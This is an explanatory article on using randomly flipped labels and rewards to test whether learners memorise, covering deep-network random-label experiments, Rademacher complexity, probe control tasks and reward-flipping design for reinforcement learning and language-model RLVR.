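# Flipping Rewards and Labels at Random to Test Whether a Learner Memorises

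## Memorising, generalising and the idea of the test

Flipping labels or rewards at random tests whether a machine-learning system can memorise the cases it trains on. Such a system, called a learner, adjusts itself until it does well on a set of examples. It can do this by finding a rule that connects the examples with the right answers, or by storing the answer to each example. A high score on those examples does not show which method it used. If the answers are random, there is no rule to find, so a high score can only come from storing them.

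Take twenty photographs and toss a coin for each one. Heads, the label is "cat"; tails, it is "dog", whatever the photograph shows. Write the labels down, keep them fixed, and train a learner on the twenty pairs until it gives the written label every time. Nothing in a photograph predicts a coin toss. A learner that had stored nothing about these tosses would get about ten right, and would get all twenty with a probability of 1 in 2^20, roughly one in a million. (Keeping the labels fixed matters: with a new toss at every showing there would be nothing stable to store.)

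A learner that reproduces all twenty labels has stored them, even if it uses an odd rule such as "cat if the top left corner is darker than the bottom right, unless there is grass". It would have had to pick that rule out of a million or so others because it matched these tosses, so the choice of rule stores the tosses' twenty bits of information. On a twenty-first photograph, with its own toss, the rule does no better than a guess.

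The twenty pairs are the training set. A test set consists of further cases from the same source that the learner never trains on, and the generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the two. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, write it in terms of error:

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}(f) = R[f] - R_S[f]$$

Here $R_S[f]$ is the average error of the predictor $f$ on the training set $S$, and $R[f]$ is its expected error on a new case. For the coin-toss photographs, the training error is 0 and the expected error on a new photograph is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2.

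Nobody can compute the true error $R[f]$ exactly, so it is estimated on a test set. For a predictor that does not depend on the $n$ cases in the sample, the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$. With 95% confidence, the measured error is therefore at most about 12 percentage points too low on 100 test cases, and about 1.2 points too low on 10,000. The bound does not apply to the training set, because the learner used those cases to build the predictor.

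Memorisation means fitting training cases by storing facts that are specific to them and do not help on new cases. Researchers often use the word more loosely. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) give no formal definition and treat memorisation as whatever neural networks do when they train on noise. Their prime example is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which stores the training set and labels a new case by the stored cases closest to it. The example is slightly awkward because on real data the stored cases do help with new ones.

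Storage also does not have to work like a lookup table. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on fixed random labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with different random starting points came to agree on the training images but disagreed on new ones, so what they had stored did not carry over. Yet as the training set grew, a network needed to see each image fewer times before it had memorised the whole set, which would not happen if it stored each pair of image and label completely independently.

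Effective capacity is how much arbitrary data a given model, trained by a given procedure, fits in practice. The procedure belongs in the definition because a network may be able to represent a solution that its training would never reach. Arpit and colleagues define the effective capacity of a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ (the model together with its training recipe) as a set of hypotheses:

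$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \bigcup_{\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of input-output functions that the algorithm can reach when it trains on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ (there may be several, because training involves chance), and the union combines these sets over all possible datasets. Longer training or a bigger network can enlarge the effective capacity. Nobody can list all the functions in this union, but a practical way to gauge its size is to train on randomly labelled cases and add more until the training score starts to drop. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, did not reach that point with ordinary image networks on all of CIFAR-10.

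### Can it, did it, will it

It is easy to confuse whether a learner can memorise a given number of cases, whether it did memorise them when it trained on the real task, and whether it will do well on new cases. Training on random labels directly tests the first. It shows what the learner does when memorising is the only way to score well, but a learner that has another way may use that instead.

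To find out whether a network did memorise real data, we have to look at how it trains on that data. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits for a single pass, 100 times over, from different random starting points. With real data, the network classified many images correctly almost every time, or wrongly almost every time. With noise, the images were much closer to equally hard. If the networks stored each image separately, all images should be about equally hard, so the spread on real data suggests that the networks were picking up patterns that some images fit better than others. This is indirect evidence against wholesale storage of real data, but a network could still learn the pattern and also store the odd images that don't fit it.

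A learner that is able to memorise, or that has a perfect training score, can still generalise well. Hardt and Recht report an image network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters and only 50,000 training images. It makes no errors on the training images and still gets 89% of the test images right, or 86% without the usual precautions against overfitting (a good fit to the training cases with poor results on new ones). The same kind of network can also fit random labels.

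A network can memorise random labels and still learn features that are useful for real tasks. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks that did both when trained on random labels with data augmentation, which means altering each image slightly every time it is used, for instance by cropping it. The networks fitted the random labels only in their last layers.

### Reinforcement learning in one maze

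In all the cases so far, the learning is "supervised", meaning that someone gives the learner the answers. In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and it acts and gets a score, or reward, for what it does. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses a maze in which the agent moves around a grid, looking for objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones.

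The state is the situation at a given moment: the walls, the objects and the agent's own position. An action is one move. A reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and a policy is the agent's way of choosing actions given the state. An episode is one run of the game, from the start to the end or to a time limit, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The experimenters scaled the rewards so that the best possible return in any maze was 2.1. Many algorithms discount later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

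An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find out that another one is better. It therefore needs to explore, which means trying some actions to learn from them. The simplest way is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

A level is one fixed configuration of the maze. A program usually builds it from a random seed, a number that determines every "random" choice in the construction, so the same seed always gives the same level. This makes levels the natural unit for separating training from testing, but researchers were slow to use them this way. They customarily trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected that such scores offer little insight into generalisation, and noted that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video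 game often fail badly on the eleventh.

Another episode on a training level nearly repeats a case the learner has already seen. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of noise is the seed. The Brute algorithm exploits this to an extreme. It searches for a good sequence of button presses and replays it without using the screen as input. Brute once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

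Researchers responded by adding randomness at evaluation time, for example by starting the agent in an unexpected place or by sometimes repeating its previous action. That defeats Brute. It did not expose the neural-network agents in the maze study, which kept their high scores on the training levels under both kinds of disturbance and then did poorly on new ones. The remedy is to keep two separate pools of seeds. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau accordingly define the gap as mean training return minus mean test return:

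$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\text{training seed } i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G(\text{test seed } j)$$

$G$ is the return that the trained policy collects in an episode from that seed. This formula subtracts in the opposite order from the supervised one because a high return is good and a high error is bad. In both formulas, a positive gap means better performance on familiar cases.

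In the simplest maze, agents with an image-processing network reached the same training score, 2.1, whether they trained on 10 levels or 10,000. On new levels, the agents trained on 10 levels scored about −0.1, while those trained on 10,000 scored 2.1. The number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the task. About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards. In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure generalisation, overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000 levels.

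An agent passes through many states in each of the ten levels, so a level can't be counted as one training example the way a photograph can. There is therefore no single obvious count of what the agent would have to store.

### What changes when the learner acts

A supervised learner receives the photographs whatever it does, whereas an agent's actions determine what data it collects. If it always turns left, it collects experience of the left-hand corridors, and its training data changes as its policy changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out that this violates the standard supervised learning assumption that cases are independent draws from one unchanging source.

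A low score on a memorisation test is harder to interpret for a reinforcement learning agent than for a supervised learner. A supervised learner that cannot fit random labels has probably run out of capacity or training time, but an agent that scores poorly on random rewards may have explored too little to find them. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues note that such an agent can get stuck in a mediocre strategy, which looks from outside like a failure to fit the training data.

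A reward also rates only the action that the agent took, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes it, whereas a label gives the right answer even after a wrong guess. With two possible answers, this difference matters little, because failure with one implies that the other is right. With ten equally likely answers, a label carries about 3.3 bits of information, while a right-or-wrong signal on a single guess carries less than half a bit. If an experimenter flips the reward of an object that the agent never touches, the flip never enters the training data.

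Finally, one reward may follow many actions. In CoinRun the only reward is for reaching a coin at the far end of the level, which takes a very good player between 50 and 500 steps. The agent can't tell from that reward which jumps mattered, so it has to work this out over many episodes. Flipping the reward would affect what the agent learns about every step that led to it.

These differences are probably much of the reason Zhang, Ballas and Pineau wrote that the random-label test "does not extend directly to the RL setting", and randomised the reward function instead.

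### Language models as agents

Language models now train this way too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a complete attempt at an answer, called a rollout. A program then checks the answer. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it passes a fixed rule and 0 if it does not. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, reinforces the rollouts that score above their group's average.

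Murphy describes the question as the state and the entire answer, including the reasoning, as a single action. Each token (a word or a piece of one) can also be treated as an action. This makes the delay in reward easy to see, because every token in the response gets the same reward, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. The prompt corresponds to the maze level. It can recur many times in training, and only prompts kept out of training measure generalisation.

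Exploration is also a problem here. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that positive signals may be rare in RLVR. If every rollout for a hard problem fails, none scores above the group average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

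## Random labels in supervised learning

Statisticians scrambled labels long before anyone trained a neural network on them. Suppose a gardener picks four of her eight plants at random, fertilises them, and finds that they grow taller on average than the other four. She could have picked four plants in 70 ways, and for each she uses the heights she measured to work out the difference in average height between those four and the other four. If the fertiliser had no effect, her actual choice would give the largest difference only one time in 70.

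This is a randomisation test, and Zhang and colleagues describe their 2016 experiment on image networks as a variant of it. The gardener scrambles labels to learn about fertiliser, but someone who trains a network on random labels already knows that the labels have nothing to do with the images. A high training score is therefore a finding about the network.

### How well a set of rules fits coin tosses

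Learning theory already had a measure of the ability to fit noise, the empirical Rademacher complexity:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{\sigma}\;\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\;\frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the learner can choose from, and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the training cases. Each rule $h$ assigns +1 or −1 to every case, and each $\sigma_i$ is a coin toss with the same two values, so the product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is +1 when the rule and the toss agree and −1 when they disagree. A rule's agreement with the tosses is the average of this product over the $n$ cases, which is 0 if the rule matches half the tosses and 1 if it matches them all. The "max" is the highest agreement that any rule in $\mathcal{H}$ reaches for a given set of tosses, and the complexity is the average of this maximum over all $2^n$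 ways the tosses can fall.

Take three points on a line and the rules "minus up to some threshold, plus after it". Depending on where the threshold lies, these rules label the points +++, −++, −−+ or −−−. Three coins can fall in eight ways. In four of them some rule matches all three tosses, with an agreement of 1. In the other four (++−, +−+, +−− and −+−) the best rule matches two tosses and misses one, with an agreement of 1/3. The complexity is therefore

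$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{8} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A single rule would have a complexity of 0, and a set of rules that could produce all eight labellings would have a complexity of 1.

The measure matters because it limits how misleading a training score can be. As Bartlett and Mendelson showed in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002), with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in the set satisfies

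$$R[h] \le R_S[h] + \mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R[h]$ is the true error, $R_S[h]$ is the training error, and $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$ is the complexity averaged over possible training sets. (Their own definition uses absolute values and twice the scale, so their bound contains half of it.) With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.012. If the complexity is 0.05 and the training error 0.02, the true error is at most about 8%. If the complexity is 1, the bound allows an error above 100%, which is no information at all.

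One round of tosses is usually enough for an estimate. A further result of Bartlett and Mendelson implies that the chance of a single round on 50,000 cases missing the average by 0.05 or more, on their doubled scale, is below one in a million. Finding the best rule for the tosses is harder. Nobody can search through all the rules that a neural network can express, so the experimenter trains the network on the tosses and uses whatever rule training finds. That can understate how well the set of rules fits noise, but it can't overstate it for those tosses.

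### Flipping half the labels

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi proposed a closely related measure in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* (2002). They wanted to choose between simpler and more complex sets of rules without holding out any data for testing, so they used one half of the sample as a substitute for new data.

For a rule $f$, let $L_1(f)$ be its error rate on the first half of the training cases and $L_2(f)$ its error rate on the second half. The maximum discrepancy is the largest value of $L_1(f) - L_2(f)$ over all rules in the set. If some rule has a very high error rate on one half and a very low one on the other, a low error rate on one batch of cases guarantees little about the error rate on the next.

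Finding that rule looks awkward, because the learner has to do as badly as possible on half the data and as well as possible on the rest. Flipping labels turns this into an ordinary training problem. With two-valued labels, reverse every label in the first half. A rule that was wrong about a case is now right about it, so its error rate on that half becomes $1 - L_1(f)$. Its error on the whole modified sample is

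$$\frac{1 - L_1(f)}{2} + \frac{L_2(f)}{2} = \frac{1 - \left(L_1(f) - L_2(f)\right)}{2}.$$

The difference between the halves grows as this error falls, so the experimenter can find the maximum discrepancy by retraining the learner in the usual way on the half-flipped data. The maximum discrepancy is 1 minus twice the lowest error the learner reaches. If the retrained learner gets 30 of 200 cases wrong, the error is 0.15 and the discrepancy is 0.7. The discrepancy would be 1 if the learner fitted all 200 cases and 0 if it still got 100 wrong.

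Bartlett and colleagues add the discrepancy to the ordinary training error as a penalty, make a small correction for the number of sets of rules compared, and pick the set with the lowest total. In a second version, they flip each case's label independently at random and average the penalty over many rounds. For two-valued labels, a flip probability of one half makes the labels purely random, and the penalty equals the Rademacher complexity above.

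These penalties found some use with small models. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011), in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, compared the two on linear classifiers and described the error bounds as reliable but not tight. Su (2020), in *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction*, used both in econometrics to choose models for decisions such as whether to buy a share, where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The 2016 experiment showed that the penalties are useless as bounds for large neural networks.

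### The 2016 experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained several standard image networks on CIFAR-10 under six conditions. The first used the true labels. The second replaced each label, with probability $p$, with a random one of the ten classes. This was sometimes the original class, so the share of labels that changed was a little below $p$. The third made every label random. The last three changed the images rather than the labels. The fourth shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fifth shuffled each image differently, and the sixth replaced the pixels with random values of matching mean and variance.

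The random labels stayed fixed from one pass through the data to the next. The experimenters also used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) as for the true labels. Because the network, optimiser and settings were the same, only the labels can explain a difference in the results. The table compares runs without regularisation, the usual precautions against overfitting. ImageNet contains about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

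| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

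Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance, but the high training accuracy was surprising. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes requires storing about 166,000 bits, only a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's 1.6 million parameters. On ImageNet, the network stored roughly 12 million bits, even though the experimenters had not tuned anything to help it.

Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. The networks needed several passes through the data before they began to fit the random labels, but then they converged quickly. They began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because real photographs of the same class resemble each other, so a network has to separate them before it can give them different labels. With partly corrupted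 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the level increased. At intermediate levels, the networks therefore used the pattern that remained and also memorised the corrupted labels.

A short proof in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ cases that consist of $d$ numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The proof doesn't show that training would find those weights, which is why the experiment was needed.

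### What the result ruled out

The standard explanation of good generalisation was that the learner chooses from a limited set of rules. If few rules are available and one of them fits the training data, the fit is unlikely to be an accident. A set that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity near 1, so for these networks the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. The same is true of bounds based on an older measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way.

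*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the debate, explains why the random-label result rules out the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the rules a network can express. If training could reach only a simple set of rules, training error and true error would have to be close. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would be high too, but it was zero or close to it.

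Explanations based on the training algorithm had a similar problem. Uniform stability measures how much a learner's output can change when one training case changes. It is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for a network that generalises well and for one that has fitted noise. Regularisation did not adequately explain generalisation either. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with two common regularisers, although Alexnet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

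The experiment left open explanations that depend on the data or on which of the many perfect fits training selects. It also did not refute any theorem. A small set of rules guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but a learner can do well on new data without that guarantee.

### Patterns first, then noise

The main reply to the 2016 result is that a network that can memorise may not do so on real data. Arpit and colleagues tested this by comparing how networks train on real data and on noise. They found differences in how hard individual images are, which suggested that real images share patterns. They also found a difference in timing.

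They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked the network's accuracy on clean validation images, which it did not train on. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as training accuracy kept rising. So the network first learned patterns that hold for new images and only later memorised the random labels, and memorising them damaged some of what it had learned.

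Arpit and colleagues call an image critical if a change too small for a person to notice can alter the network's predicted class. They use the share of critical images to measure how complicated the network's decisions are, because many critical images mean that the boundaries between classes wind closely around the data. The share rose sharply as the network moved on from real patterns to noise, and it was higher for noisier datasets.

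As the training set grew, the time needed to fit it perfectly increased much more for noise than for real data. This would make sense if the network can classify a new real image mostly from what it has already learned, but has to store something new for every noise image.

The timing result is good evidence that networks do not fit real data by memorisation alone. However, the experiments used small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on the partly corrupted data the networks evidently both learned general patterns and memorised examples.

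Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisation can greatly slow memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the training score on random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real validation images. This is consistent with the 2016 finding that regularisation is not what makes networks generalise, since it can still change how much noise they fit in a given time. Comparing the random-label scores of two networks with different amounts of dropout would therefore be misleading.

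### Benign interpolation

Interpolation means fitting every training case exactly, and it is called benign when the learner still does well on new cases. Models other than deep networks can also interpolate benignly. Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of handwritten digits exactly by solving one large system of linear equations, and the resulting model misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits.

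Sterkenburg and colleagues give a simple argument for why bounds on the gap can't explain this when data are noisy. If the labels are so unreliable that even the best possible rule is wrong on 10% of new cases, a learner that fits every training label has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 10%. Its gap is at least 10 percentage points however much data it trains on, so no valid bound on it can shrink towards zero.

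Researchers have mostly turned to another explanation, that among all the rules that fit the data perfectly, training tends to find a simple one. For linear models, the usual training method, started from zero, provably finds the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm. In other versions of the explanation, the simple rule is a smooth function or one with a short description.

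Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may have such a preference but argue that the explanation has a gap. The classical theorems connect good generalisation with a small *set* of rules, whereas the new accounts rely on the simplicity of an *individual* rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem showing that simple individual rules generalise well. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on how one writes it down. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ look simple because they have a single adjustable number, but their VC dimension is infinite.

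The digit experiment supports their doubts. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, although a smaller norm is supposed to mean a simpler rule. A preference for simple rules might still work because real data happen to contain simple patterns, but that assumption about the data must be justified separately.

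### Random labels alongside the real task

Training on random labels replaces the real task, so it can't show how much a network memorises while it learns something useful. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) keep each training image's true label and add a random one, drawn once at the start. The network trains on the true labels, while a small extra layer, the random-label head, learns to predict the random labels from the network's internal features (the numbers it computes from an image). Only the head learns from the random labels, so the measurement doesn't disturb the main task.

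On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head of a vision transformer reached about 70% accuracy by the end of training, compared with 0.001% for guessing. Accuracy on these labels began to rise around the twentieth pass through the data, slightly before training and test accuracy on the real task diverged. Heads attached to the first layer scored close to zero, and heads on later layers did much better.

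The 70% depends on both the head and the features. The network never trains on the random labels, so the head has to store them, and a head that is too small scores badly whatever the network has learned. The features must carry enough detail about individual images for one layer to attach an arbitrary label to each. Becker and colleagues checked that the head couldn't fit the labels without this detail. When they froze an untrained network and trained only the head, it failed. Across networks of different widths, the head's accuracy also correlated strongly with the training score of a whole network on random labels. This is decent evidence that training makes features more specific to individual images, but weaker evidence that the network relies on those details for the real task.

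An established definition of memorisation counts a training case as memorised if a network gets it right only when that case was in the training set. On CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, scores based on this definition had a correlation of just 0.08 with the head's accuracy on the same images. These scores are high for unusual images that a network can't work out from others, while the head can also succeed on ordinary ones.

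The head can be turned into a penalty. While it tries to predict the random labels, an additional term in the training objective pushes the network to change its features so that the head fails. This worked, in the sense that the head's accuracy fell to the level of guessing under a strong enough penalty. The effect on the real task depended on the data:

- On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. With ten heads in parallel it reached 69.2%.
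- On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy got worse, even under a weak penalty.
- On smaller portions of ImageNet the benefit disappeared. On a version with few images for some classes, the penalised network did not learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising individual examples helps when a class has too few of them to show what its members have in common. A new image may then resemble one stored example more than it fits any pattern the network could have found. Part of the CIFAR-100 result arises because some test images are near-copies of training images, so memorising the training images directly improves test accuracy. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without the near-copies.

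In one check, they applied the same penalty but reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so there was nothing stable to memorise. The head did no better than guessing, and test accuracy did not improve at any strength of the penalty. The gain on ImageNet therefore came from suppressing memorisation, not from a side effect of the extra term.

Suppressing memorisation in one place may also move it elsewhere. When the penalty acted on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Someone who saw only the low score on the final layer would have thought the network had stopped memorising.

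### Random labels as a check on probes

Researchers also use random labels to check probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal representation of a word and predicts a property of the word, such as its part of speech. If the probe does well, the representation may encode the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from information in the representation or from memorisation. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The representation can't contain these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

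They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout didn't reliably help, unlike in Arpit and colleagues' experiments with image networks.

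Here each word gets one random tag that it keeps in every sentence, whereas the 2016 experiment randomised the label of each example separately. A probe that has memorised the tag for "table" will therefore be right about "table" in sentences it has never seen, so high accuracy on new sentences would not show that it had learned a rule. The experimenter has to know what each random label was assigned to before interpreting a test score. The maze experiments with flipped rewards raise the same issue.

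Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike natural language, because each word has the same tag everywhere, whereas many English words, such as "love", can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. It also objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Selectivity relies on the assumption that a representation can't help with a random task. But a probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the tag, and some representations make the word much easier to recognise than others.

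## How to design a reward-flipping test

A reward-flipping test applies the random-label idea to reinforcement learning. The experimenter reverses the sign of some rewards at random, keeps the reversals fixed, trains an agent, and compares its training score with the score the original rule would earn. If the design is sound, the agent can beat that score only by memorising which rewards were reversed.

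Many of the examples below use an invented maze game in which diamonds are worth +1 and bombs −1. Each object gives its reward once and then disappears. The agent can see an object's type, but not whether the sign of its reward has changed.

### What to flip

The unit of a flip is whatever gets its own coin toss. In a maze the natural unit is the object, and the 2018 maze study by Zhang and colleagues used a separate toss for each object. A task such as balancing a pole has no objects, so the study of continuous control by Zhang and colleagues divided the range of states into regions and gave some regions a random reward multiplier. For a language model the unit is usually the prompt.

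If one coin toss decides whether to flip all the rewards in a level, an agent that can remember the last few moments could touch one diamond, see whether the reward was +1 or −1, and then know the sign of everything else. It would score well without having stored anything from earlier episodes. With a separate toss for each object, one sign gives no information about the others.

With language models, there are more ways to flip rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and checked the programs with three unit tests. They flipped either a single test result or all the results of a rollout, and did so either for each rollout separately or for the whole group of rollouts at once. The expected reward is the same in all four cases, but with 10% flips, Qwen3 8B's best validation score was about 0.89 for group-level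 flips and 0.85 to 0.86 for rollout-level flips, against 0.90 without noise. Some of these figures come from only two runs, but a difference is plausible because GRPO scores each rollout against its group, and separate flips distort that comparison.

In a memorisation test, it makes sense to flip the reward for every answer to a chosen prompt. A model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a flip attached to one rollout would almost never come up again.

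### Flips the learner can recognise

The agent can only memorise a flip if it can identify the case from its input. The usual method is to draw the flips from a random generator seeded with the level's number, so that the same level always has the same reward signs. The agent doesn't see this number, so it has to recognise the level from the walls and the positions of the objects.

Hewitt and Liang noted a similar limit for their random word tags, since a probe can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training. In a maze, suppose that every level has a twin that looks identical but has its own independent flips, with p = 0.5. An agent that doesn't keep track of the rewards it receives during an episode can't tell the twins apart. Its best strategy is to take only the objects that are positive in both, which is a quarter of them on average. With four objects per level, its highest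 possible average score falls from 2 to 1. An agent that does keep track can touch an object whose sign differs between the twins and learn which twin it is in, which raises the highest possible average to about 1.5.

The flips also must not follow a pattern that carries over to other levels. If the reward for blue diamonds is flipped in every level, the agent can simply learn to avoid blue diamonds. If the sign of the reward depends on an object's square in the grid, the agent can learn which squares are good or bad and use that in levels it has never seen. Each combination of level and object therefore needs its own coin toss.

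Memorising the flips doesn't have to harm performance on new levels. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the ideal learner for a random-tag task looks up the tags of known words and gives every new word the most common tag. Similarly, the ideal agent in a reward-flipping test looks up the reward signs in levels it knows and, as long as fewer than half the signs are flipped, follows the original rule everywhere else.

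Finally, each level has to come up many times. If training passes through the levels only once, the agent has no chance to use what it stored.

### Why the flips must persist

Suppose instead that the program tosses a new coin every time it pays a reward. The agent receives the original reward $r$ with probability $1-p$ and $-r$ with probability $p$, so on average it gets

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r.$$

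A return is a sum of rewards, so flipping multiplies the expected return of every policy by the same factor, $1-2p$. For p below 0.5 this factor is positive, so the policy that was best without noise is still best. Remembering past tosses doesn't help, since they are independent of the next one. The highest expected return an agent can get is therefore $1-2p$ times the best original one.

With persistent flips, an agent that treats all levels alike still earns $1-2p$ times the original return on average. But the bomb in the north corner of level 17 now gives a reward of +1 on every visit, so an agent that recognises the level can learn to seek it out. Both kinds of noise lower the first agent's average return by the same amount, but an agent can recover the loss by memorising levels only when the flips are persistent.

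Fresh noise is a problem of estimation rather than memory, and Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a method for it. Let $e_+$ be the chance that a positive reward turns negative and $e_-$ the chance of the opposite. For rewards of +1 and −1 that flip equally often ($e_+ = e_- = p$), their method replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r}{1-2p}.$$

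At p = 0.2, the correction divides each reward by 1 − 2p = 0.6, so the agent trains on +1.67 or −1.67 instead of +1 or −1. The average for a diamond is 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1, which is its true value. The correction also increases the variance. The paper's bound on the number of samples the agent needs grows with $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is about 2.8 at p = 0.2 and 25 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.5, the correction would divide by zero.

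If the flip rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting many rewards for the same state and action and treating the majority value as the true one. This works when flips are drawn anew on each visit, because they average out. For a bomb whose reward has been persistently flipped, a majority vote over a thousand visits would still give +1.

Experiments with language models give the argument some support. Plesner and colleagues redrew their flips every time a prompt came up, and they say that this does not model a verifier with lasting blind spots. With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's late validation scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free runs at flip rates up to 20%, though the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

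*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that when a verifier's false positive and false negative rates differ, the factor becomes $J = 1 - (\text{false positive rate}) - (\text{false negative rate})$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows training when J is positive, and that more computation can't make training succeed when J is zero or negative. But Gupta and Joshi mention a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. The argument shows which policy is best on average, but a particular training run may still fail to find it.

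The argument also needs every reward to shrink by the same factor, and some designs break this condition:

- If the program flips the objects' rewards but leaves a time penalty alone, the penalty becomes relatively larger. At p = 0.45 a diamond is worth only 0.1 on average, so a detour that costs 0.2 in penalties no longer pays.
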